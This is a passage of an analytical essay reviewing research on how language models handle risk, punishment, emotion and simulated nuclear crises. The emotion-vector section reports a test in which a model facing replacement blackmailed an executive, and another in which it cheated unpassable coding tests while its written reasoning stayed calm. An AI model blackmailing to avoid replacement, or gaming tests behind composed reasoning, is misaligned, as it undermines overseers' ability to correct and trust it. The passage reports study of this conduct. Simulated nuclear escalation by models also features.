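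Payne argues that the models were not just repeating what they had read about prospect theory, because a model that had memorized the rule "gamble when you are losing" should have gambled in the career scenario as well. This is a good argument against one kind of memorization, but the models could have been repeating the standard advice in each field, which is for trailing teams to attack and for workers in a dying industry to find steady jobs. Payne might not mind this objection, because he thinks people also rely on rules of thumb they get from their language.

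### Loss aversion in newer models

Measuring loss aversion requires a bet that mixes a gain with a loss, so, strictly speaking, Payne's scenarios do not measure it. If every option is a loss, making losses hurt twice as much does not change how the options rank.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, used such bets. They gave a gambling game to four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and compared the results with those of 747 people. In some rounds the player could refuse a coin toss and get nothing, or accept it and either win G points or lose L. The researchers' equation implies that a player tends to accept when

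G^α > λL^α.

α describes how the value function bends, and λ is loss aversion. At λ = 1, losses and gains count equally. The estimated λ was 2.72 for GPT-3.5 and 0.57 for GPT-4.1, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were close to the human players. If α is 1, a player with GPT-3.5's loss aversion will risk 100 points on a fair coin toss only to win more than 272. A player with GPT-4.1's loss aversion will take the same risk to win anything above 57, even though a toss to win 57 or lose 100 loses 21.5 points on average.

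Wang and colleagues suggest that later training rewarded mathematically sound advice and so weakened the bias. They did not test this, and they told all players to maximize their points, which encourages calculation.

Other models give similar results. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, estimated λ, the loss-aversion score, at 0.88 to 1.59 for nine models, compared with about 2 for people. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports values near 1 for reasoning versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. It also reports that some simpler models gave answers that made no sense, such as accepting a bet more readily when the possible loss was larger. Loss-aversion scores for those models mean very little.

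Payne's original expectation looks about right for many recent models on small bets. Those bets don't settle how the models would treat territory, because a model can give equal weight to winning and losing a pound and still take greater risks for land that the prompt describes as its own.

### Which biases grow with capability

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues put 16 classic psychology questions to 12 models. Six questions were about preferences (what someone wants) and ten were about beliefs (what someone thinks is true).

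One of the preference questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. Someone receives $1,000 and then chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In a second scenario, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both scenarios, the safe option leaves the person with $1,500, and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the safe option in the first scenario and gamble in the second, though only the description differs.

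More advanced models answered questions about preferences more like people do. Claude 2 mostly answered as people do on one of the six questions, and the later Claude 3 Opus did so on four. More advanced models also made fewer errors on questions about beliefs, such as how much to conclude from a small sample. Gemini 1.0 Pro mostly got two of the ten questions right, and Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten. Bini and colleagues suspect that RLHF pushes models' preferences toward human ones, while more data and computing power improve their beliefs, but they did not test either explanation.

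Telling models to think like a rational investor reduced their biases slightly. But adding a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, reduced rational answers to the three questions about the theory by about 29 percent. A model given a description of human error may imitate it.

The models in that study date from the GPT-4 era, and the trend in preferences appears to have reversed since then. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) found that newer models were generally closer to risk-neutral and more consistent. In one test, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, worth 10 on average, and a sure amount. GPT-4.1 was indifferent when the sure amount was about 7.6 tokens, so it would accept a lower average payoff to avoid risk. GPT-5.1 was indifferent at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at 9.5, which the test counts as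 risk-neutral. The researchers think newer models are more consistent because they more often calculate each option's average payoff and choose the highest.

This limits how far Payne's account of language games applies to current models. One version of GPT-5.6 treated very different situations simply as numerical bets and gave surprisingly little weight to legal or moral constraints. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and more responsive to what a decision was about, and Claude Opus 5.5 was more cautious still and often refused to choose. Greater capability therefore doesn't lead to a single attitude toward risk. Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with even odds, so their results provide little evidence about how models treat a small chance of catastrophe, which matters more in a nuclear crisis.

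### Paying to punish

Retaliation is harder to explain in a purely calculating machine, because the one who retaliates often loses more than they gain. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 AI agents with 1,159 adults over 796,100 decisions. The agents were four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) given different personas. In each round, one player divided 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points and no stake in the division could give up between 0 and 9 of those points to wipe out the divider's earnings.

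People punished more when the split was less fair, and less when punishment was more expensive. The models punished more often than people did. Their rate of punishment jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed high as the split became more unequal. Cost generally deterred the models less than it deterred people, and GPT-3.5 even punished more as the price rose.

The researchers also asked people and agents to rate how pleasant or unpleasant they felt. When divisions were unfair, worse ratings were associated with more punishment. The correlation was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people, where −1 would be a perfect negative correlation. When the researchers did not ask for a rating, punishment fell, and in three of the four models it fell more than in people.

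Liu and colleagues take this as causal evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. A more modest explanation is that a language model continues from the text it has already produced, so one that has just given its mood as −60 is likely to make a choice that suits a bad mood. The experiment shows that a stated emotion affects the next decision, but not that the emotion was there before the model was asked about it.

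The work on gains and losses supports this caution. When Marks and Vollberg asked nine models how outcomes would feel, eight rated gains as more intense than equal losses, while people doing the same task rate the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the maximum intensity and large losses at about half that. This imbalance largely disappeared when the models made choices, and their ratings did not reliably explain those choices better than the amounts of money did. A model's description of its feelings can therefore differ both from what people report and from what the model does.

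A readiness to punish would matter in a crisis, whatever its cause. Omohundro's hypothetical machine gave itself a desire for retribution to make its threats believable, whereas these models punished without any such plan, though doing so left them worse off. An opponent who knew this might hesitate to cheat them, but a government that relied on such a model could end up in a damaging dispute over a difference as small as a 16–14 split.

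### Emotion vectors in Claude

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its own reports. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026).

They began with 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "vengeful". For each word Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character in that state, without using the word or its synonyms. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over all the stories for one emotion, then subtracted the average over all emotions:

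v(emotion) = average activation for that emotion − average activation for all emotions.

The researchers isolated a direction in the model's activity that distinguishes, say, desperation from other emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral conversations, and they call the result an emotion vector.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the rest of the message was unchanged and still sounded cheerful.

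Sofroniew and colleagues then added or subtracted vectors while the model was working, a technique called steering. Adding "blissful" while Claude read about an activity raised Claude's preference for it by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rate chess players. With that increase, Claude would choose an activity about 77 percent of the time against an alternative it had previously been evenly split on. Adding "hostile" lowered the score by 303 points, which would reduce that rate to about 15 percent.

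They also steered an earlier version of the model during a blackmail test, because the final version too often recognized that it was being tested. In the test, the model worked as a company's email assistant and learned that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| More "desperate" | 72% |
| Less "calm" | 66% |
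| Less "desperate" | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% |

The threat and the opportunity for blackmail were the same in every run, yet the blackmail rate ranged from 0 to 72 percent depending on a vector. This adds to the argument from instrumental convergence, because something other than the usefulness of blackmail affected whether the model resorted to it.

A small increase in anger led to more blackmail, but a large increase made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which threw away its leverage. Reducing nervousness also led to more blackmail, apparently because the model had fewer moral doubts. Accounts of leaders in a crisis describe similar behavior, since anger may lead them to carry out a threat that was more useful before they acted on it, and confidence may keep them from asking whether they should make the threat at all.

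Emotion vectors could also change a model's behavior without leaving a visible trace in its text. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time when steered strongly against the "desperate" vector and about 70 percent of the time when steered strongly toward it. In one example, its written reasoning remained composed while it cheated.

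The researchers call these effects functional emotions, meaning patterns of behavior modeled on those of an emotional person and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that Claude feels anything, and they did not find a lasting mood. The representations mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the same ones are used for Claude, the user and characters in a story. Most of them seem to come from the original training on human text. Later training made Claude more "brooding" and "gloomy", and less "playful" and "spiteful".

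Critics have questioned even the narrower claim. According to *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a much simpler method, which represents each word by the words that appear near it in ordinary text, can also identify the emotion in passages that never name it. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest contains many words that often appear near "desperate". Finding an emotion in a model's activations therefore does not prove that the model understands it, since word associations alone could explain the finding. The objection is about what the vectors represent, so it does not affect the steering results, which show what happens when someone changes them.

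*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects on different grounds that an animal's emotion reorganizes its attention, decision speed and motivation all at once. The paper finds no such general reorganization in Claude, although Claude's representations do change its output. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly interprets the evidence as being about emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

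### Imitation, function and feeling

These findings can be interpreted in three ways. A model may imitate emotional people, producing the words and choices that usually follow an insult or a loss. It may have functional emotions, which are internal states that change its decisions roughly as fear or anger would, or it may actually feel something.

A language model that imitates human text can also have functional emotions. Predicting what a desperate character will do next requires some representation of desperation. If the model then plays an assistant by the same method, that representation can affect what the assistant does. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author writing a character. The comparison is useful, but unlike an author, a model with access to email might send the blackmail letter it writes. An emotion learned by imitation can therefore have real consequences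 once a model is able to act.

Imitation could explain both Payne's framing effects and the punishment ratings. The steering experiments are the best evidence for functional emotion, because changing a model's internal state changed its behavior. None of the experiments tests for feeling. Human writing is full of descriptions of emotion, so a model could produce convincing ones whether or not it felt anything.

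Some strategic tasks, such as predicting how a humiliated rival will respond, require knowledge of emotion, which a model could get from human text without having any emotional states.

Functional emotion is one way for a machine to set priorities and hold to a threat that would hurt it to carry out, though explicit rules or calculation might also work. Claude's functional emotions look incomplete for these tasks. Its "desperate" vector became more active when it detected that it was using up its budget for a long programming job, which resembles the interrupt mechanism that Simon described. But a crisis lasts for days or weeks, and a state that follows the next few words does not last as a grudge does. A model might make up for this by rereading a record of earlier insults and reacting afresh each time. Its resentment would then last only as long as the record, and anyone who edited the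 record could end it.

Strategy does not seem to require felt emotion. Deterrence works on an opponent whose choices change under threat, and a functional state could change those choices without any experience of fear. On Damasio's view, feeling might still decide whether the outcome matters to the machine. Feeling would also affect whether people could wrong a machine by sending it to war, but that is a separate question from how well the machine can do strategy.

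## What language models do when they play national leaders

Most of the tests described so far gave a model one choice at a time, whereas a leader in a crisis makes a series of choices against an opponent who is doing the same and remembers what happened before. Payne simulated this kind of crisis for *AI Arms and Influence*, which he published in February 2026. The simulation shows how models handle threats, bluffs and defeat, but it is harder to tell whose aims they were pursuing, because Payne wrote the characters they played.

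### The crisis game

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. All three companies have since released newer models, as Payne expected, so the results may not hold for current ones.

State Alpha had better technology and more warheads, and State Beta had a much larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, and then made a decision. Each decision consisted of a signal, which the leader announced publicly, and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could wait and react.

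The models chose actions from a list of 30, which Payne adapted from Herman Kahn's "ladder" of escalation. He gave each action a number but showed the models only a description in words. Complete surrender was −95, returning all forces to their starting positions was 0, and all-out conventional war was 100. A tactical nuclear strike, which hits a military target, was 450. A threat to destroy major cities was 850, and strategic nuclear war, which destroys them, was 1,000.

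The side that took the higher action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game outright. Fighting also wore down both sides' forces, especially once it turned nuclear, but the published rules don't score civilian deaths.

Any action at the nuclear level, even an announcement, carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that moved it one to three steps up the escalation ladder. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was accidental.

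### GPT-5.2 and the deadline

Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 ended after a fixed number of turns, between 12 and 20, and whoever held more territory at that point won. Leaving out the games that models played against themselves, the results were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
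| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75 percent of them with one. Without a deadline, it held back even while losing ground, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate further than it would. With a deadline, its median highest action per game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn, reasoned that it would have no later chance to recover, and won with a tactical nuclear strike.

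In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would avoid nuclear weapons on the nineteenth as well. Instead, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. Its reputation for caution made the attack a surprise, though the transcript does not establish that GPT-5.2 had planned this from the start.

The sample is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, all six would have landed in games with a deadline only about 3 percent of the time. The stakes are a more plausible explanation, because each deadline was part of a particular scenario. In one, the government faced overthrow. In another, the briefing warned of an imminent nuclear attack and said that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest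 of the scenario.

Two details suggest that the deadline mattered. GPT-5.2 also escalated in the contest over minerals, where nobody's survival was at stake. In earlier rounds, when Payne did not enforce the deadline, GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even when told that it had to strike first to survive.

### Nuclear use without concessions

In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns and never went beyond an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Claude reached the tactical level in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. In 76 percent of all games, at least one side threatened strategic nuclear attack.

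The King's College London press release *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* describes the 95 percent as threats of nuclear strikes, while the paper describes it as tactical use. The paper's figure may slightly overstate actual use, because it covers everything from 450 upward, including threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three occasions when a state made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

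Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* also reports three strategic nuclear strikes, but only one was deliberate. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent attack. GPT-5.2 launched the other two by accident, after choosing a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Claude never went beyond threatening cities. The accidents are not evidence that GPT-5.2 was willing to destroy a country, though it had chosen to take a large risk of doing so.

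Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended, although the prompts suggested considering this. Opponents generally took accidents for deliberate aggression. People make the same mistake when they attribute others' actions to character and overlook their circumstances.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which was chosen 45 times, or about 7 percent of the time. When models de-escalated, they used less force but did not give anything up.

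Nuclear pressure seldom made opponents de-escalate. They did so after 25 percent of 268 nuclear-level actions, a category that includes mere announcements. Payne's blog post *Shall we play a game?* (2026) applies that 25 percent to the use of tactical weapons, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) applies it to nuclear use in general. The paper's figures for actual use are lower, at 18 percent in one analysis and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in another.

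Payne is puzzled and somewhat alarmed that the models made no concessions. He suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that models may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the game offered nothing in return for a concession. Territory depended on the gap between the two sides' actions, so a side that conceded lost ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. The rules also did not let the two sides end a game by agreement, which ruled out a trade like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

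### Who supplied the aims

Payne gave each leader an army and a character. Premier Beta was unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and he cared most about ideology, his state's prestige and his personal legacy. President Alpha was cautious and wanted to protect his credibility, avoid war and hold his alliance together. The scenarios added further motives. In one, three allies were watching and would reconsider their loyalty at any sign of weakness.

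The models often cited these briefings as reasons for their decisions. Gemini wrote, "As Premier Beta, my reputation is built on challenging the established order". Claude argued that its "role as aggressor" required it to press its advantage, and noted that, according to the scenario, the opportunity might not come again. In another game it accepted a high risk of escalation because looking weak "would end my personal legacy". The models were playing assigned roles, so these remarks are poor evidence that they wanted prestige themselves.

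The briefings also weaken the simulation's apparent support for some ideas about international politics. Payne reports that players reasoned about windows of opportunity in every game between a rising power and a declining one, as power transition theory predicts. But the player leading the rising power had already read in the scenario that this was its moment.

Payne anticipates the objection that he primed the models with Cold War roles. He replies that each model played both sides, Alpha and Beta, and kept its style in both, and that different models behaved very differently with identical briefings. For example, Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29 percent of its turns and Claude in 14 percent. GPT-5.2 never did, even when it was assigned the role of the unpredictable premier.

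This is a good reply to the claim that the briefings determined everything, because it shows that the play also depended on the models themselves. But the models could have contributed only a style of pursuing an aim, such as boldness or a habit of bluffing, and not an aim itself, just as two lawyers can argue the same case for the same client in very different ways.

GPT-5.2's restraint may not have come only from its briefing. Payne argues that in games without a deadline, the model seemed to put avoiding escalation above winning, and he suspects that RLHF taught it to. Some of its stated goals were close to those in the briefing. In its game against itself, it wrote that it wanted to "preserve alliance credibility while avoiding a conventional fight", apparently while playing President Alpha, whose listed concerns were almost the same. But the briefing cannot explain why it showed similar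 restraint in its other role, as Premier Beta, whose profile encouraged risk.

Even so, GPT-5.2's restraint may have been a failed attempt to win. The model tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be, so it may have expected patience to work. Holding back also keeps options open when many turns remain, but that advantage disappears near a deadline. An unchanged desire to win could therefore produce both the caution and the sudden attack.

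When GPT-5.2 ordered tactical strikes on the nineteenth turn, it specified military targets and ruled out population centers, though the rules gave no points for sparing civilians. It may have valued something besides territory. But if OpenAI trained it to avoid harming people, that aim came from OpenAI rather than the game's designer, and the model still did not originate it.

### The same score, played differently

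An earlier experiment left less room for role-playing. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperated in a round, each got 3 points, and if both defected, each got 1. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other got nothing. After each round, the match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending, depending on the tournament.

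That probability affects whether cooperation pays. Suppose the opponent cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects for the rest of the match. A match lasts 1/p rounds on average, ignoring a cap of 30 rounds. A player who always cooperates expects 3/p points. One who always defects expects 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 4 + 1/p altogether. Cooperation does better when

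3/p > 4 + 1/p, which is the same as p < 1/2.

When the game has a 10 percent chance of ending after each round, cooperation earns 30 points and defection 14. At 75 percent, cooperation earns 4 and defection about 5.3. A short horizon therefore rewards aggression even when the players' aims stay the same, which may also explain GPT-5.2's behavior near a deadline.

The models played against one another and against ten well-known strategies, such as copying the opponent's last move. After each of five phases, successful strategies gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The models made almost 32,000 decisions, and their explanations often mentioned how long the match might last and what kind of opponent they faced.

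Payne and Alloui-Cros gave every model the same prompt and the same goal of maximizing its total score. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's kept cooperating, with disastrous results against hostile opponents. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving. Payne and Alloui-Cros call these differences strategic fingerprints.

Payne sees striking parallels with the crisis simulation, but they are clearer for Google and OpenAI than for Anthropic. The forgiving Claude of 2025 was an older and smaller model than the Claude that escalated relentlessly in 2026. A style of play may be specific to one version of a model in one kind of game, rather than common to all of a company's models. It is also unclear from the experiment whether OpenAI's models valued cooperation for its own sake or misjudged what would earn the most points.

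### Games with and without an objective

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, challenged the idea that models are inclined to escalate. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, ran a wargame in which AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with an old border dispute. The players set their own agendas and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations.

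In the third version, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons. A list of moves cannot explain this change, because the players did not have one in any version. The assigned objective is the obvious explanation, but League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and present it as a hypothesis. In their first two games, the players described their moves freely and had no assigned objective. Both conditions differ from Payne's, so League and Dawson cannot tell which one kept those games peaceful.

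*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, describes another simulation with less dramatic results. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most games ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining.

In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to give advice rather than to win. They used 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, in which real states were the main actors. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the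 model.

Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, but in only about 10 percent when advising the United States. In a sample that Jensen and colleagues examined closely, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The models seem to have drawn on what they had learned about each state's aims and policies, much as Payne's players drew on their profiles. Jensen and colleagues note that some of these differences may be sound strategy, since states with weaker conventional forces may rely more on nuclear threats.

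At the other extreme, Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, told models that their leadership expected them to win a board game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. A launch would destroy the opponent and guarantee victory without retaliation. The prompt did not mention civilians or morality. The model made a single decision after nine scripted rounds. GPT-5.2 launched at least 93 percent of the time in every version, even when it was about to win anyway.

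GPT-5.2 was in all three of the larger tests. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, reached the tactical nuclear level in 64 percent of its games in Payne's test, and almost always launched in Touchent's. These figures measure different things, and the tests differ in how risky a strike would be and in what the model was supposed to achieve. But together they suggest that GPT-5.2 has no single fixed attitude to nuclear weapons. It was more willing to use them when the instructions and rules put more weight on winning.

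### Why the nuclear taboo was weak

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes this partly to a taboo, a shared sense that using one would be wrong whatever the advantage. In the crisis simulation, the models treated tactical nuclear weapons as another stage of escalation and seldom expressed horror at them. They did hesitate before strategic nuclear war, but that limit is much higher than the one human governments have observed.

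Payne offers two explanations. One is that models lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, so they reason about nuclear war in the abstract. The other is that the historical record is short and includes only crises that ended without nuclear war. Leaders may have avoided it by luck, so the human taboo against using nuclear weapons might also break under enough pressure.

The second explanation is more about people than models, and it does not explain why the models behaved as they did. It suggests that people and models may differ less than they seem to. The survey by Slovic and colleagues, in which many Americans chose a nuclear strike to save soldiers, gives this some support.

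Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look for an explanation in the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, resolve and commitment, and much less has been published on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Because deterrence depends on being believed, governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and voice their doubts in private. A model trained on public documents would learn the threats but not the doubts. Panda and Reddie present this explanation as plausible rather than proven, and it could also help explain the unused concessions.

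Touchent also ran the game in Japanese, French and Portuguese, so his experiment is relevant to both fear and training text. The table shows the share of 30 runs in which a model launched even though it was winning comfortably.

| Model | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% |

The language Claude Sonnet reasoned in affected whether it launched more than the language of the prompt did. When Touchent gave it the English prompt, it launched 93 percent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 percent if told to reason in Japanese. In Japanese it often brought up moral costs and the loss of millions of lives, which the prompt had not mentioned. In English, too, Sonnet launched less often when it used moral language, in 1 of the 13 runs with such language and 11 of the 17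 without it.

A lack of fear cannot explain this, since the same model would lack fear in every language. The difference must come from something the model learned from text, perhaps including internal states that work as emotions do. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons pays more attention to victims. That may be part of the explanation, but no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and French also reduced Sonnet's launches to zero when Sonnet was already winning. Human writing evidently contains reasons for both restraint and escalation, and which of them a model uses can depend on something as incidental as language.

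### A test for a model's own motives

League and Dawson propose an experiment with one model and one scenario. Half the games would give the players an objective, and half would let them set their own. Within each half, players would choose from a list of moves in some games and describe their moves freely in others. They estimate this would take a few hundred games. With 75 games for each of the four combinations, a fall in nuclear use from 50 to 25 percent of games would be more than three times the standard error, and so unlikely to be due to chance.

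That would show whether the objective or the list causes escalation, but not whether the model has a motive of its own. To test for a motive, the experiment would have to measure what the model will give up. Suppose the model is told to gain territory, and a nuclear strike would gain d points more than the best conventional attack. A player that cares only about territory should strike whenever d is above zero. If the model refuses until d reaches 2, avoiding a nuclear strike is worth about 2 points to it.

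The researchers could then measure this trade-off again with the model playing a cautious president, playing a proud premier, and with no assigned character. If the trade-off changes with the character, it probably comes from the role. Otherwise, it probably comes from the model. They should also tell the model in advance how the opponent will respond, so they can tell whether it avoids nuclear weapons because of an aversion to them or because it predicts that the opponent will back down.

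Developers could still have deliberately trained a model to have a stable dislike of nuclear strikes. Pride would be a more revealing test, since few developers would want a model to have it. The test could use the earlier example of the captured drone. The model's only instruction would be to keep a shipping lane open while losing as few lives and spending as little money as possible. After the rival displays the drone, the model would choose between two settlements that protect the lane equally well, one of which costs more and includes a public apology.

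An apology can be useful if it discourages future insults, so the instructions would have to state that the two countries will never deal with each other again and that nobody else will learn of the settlement. A model that still gave something up to get the apology would be pursuing a goal that nobody had assigned and that did not serve the one it was given. It might have learned this from human accounts of wounded pride, but people also learn much of their code of honor from others.

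The result would have to hold when the questions are repeated and when they are translated. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same question about escalation agreed only 43 percent of the time, so a single proud reply would be weak evidence. The researchers would also have to check that the model was not just reproducing historical events. In some Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what else was happening in the game.

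### Threats without human hesitation

A machine can change how threats work even if it has no motives of its own. A government has trouble convincing a nuclear-armed opponent that it will carry out a threat, because carrying it out would risk the government's own destruction. The opponent can reasonably expect the government's leaders to hesitate.

*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment on the effect of removing that hesitation. Schwartz and Horowitz asked members of the British Parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on any NATO country that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when a computer would carry it out automatically, and they were more willing to back down (full study in *Delegating Destruction*, 2026). Survey answers may be a poor guide to what a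 government would do in a real crisis, but the effect is in the direction that theories of commitment would predict.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, known as Dead Hand or Perimeter. If it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to a more junior officer. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that a state could instead use a similar system for conquest, by seizing territory and leaving a machine to punish anyone who intervened.

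This resembles Shulman's idea of a machine that gives itself a desire for retribution so that others will believe its threats, except that no desire is necessary. A simple rule that launches missiles when troops cross a border would make the threat just as believable. The aim belongs to the government that installs the rule, and the machine is useful to that government because it follows the rule without reconsidering.

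Those second thoughts can also prevent a disaster. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile attack was false. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) warns that people tend to trust computers too much, so the next officer in his position might believe a false warning. A fully automated system might act before anyone could correct it, and could also be hacked.

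Automated threats might work less well if the opponent is also a machine. In Payne's simulation, models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and the other side de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 percent of them. When Claude played itself, both sides had strong records of credibility, yet they used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and the game ended by the seventh. The scoring rules probably encouraged this, because players lost territory if they backed down, and the game did not count the citizens they lost if they fought on. The British respondents, by contrast, were imagining an attack on their own country.
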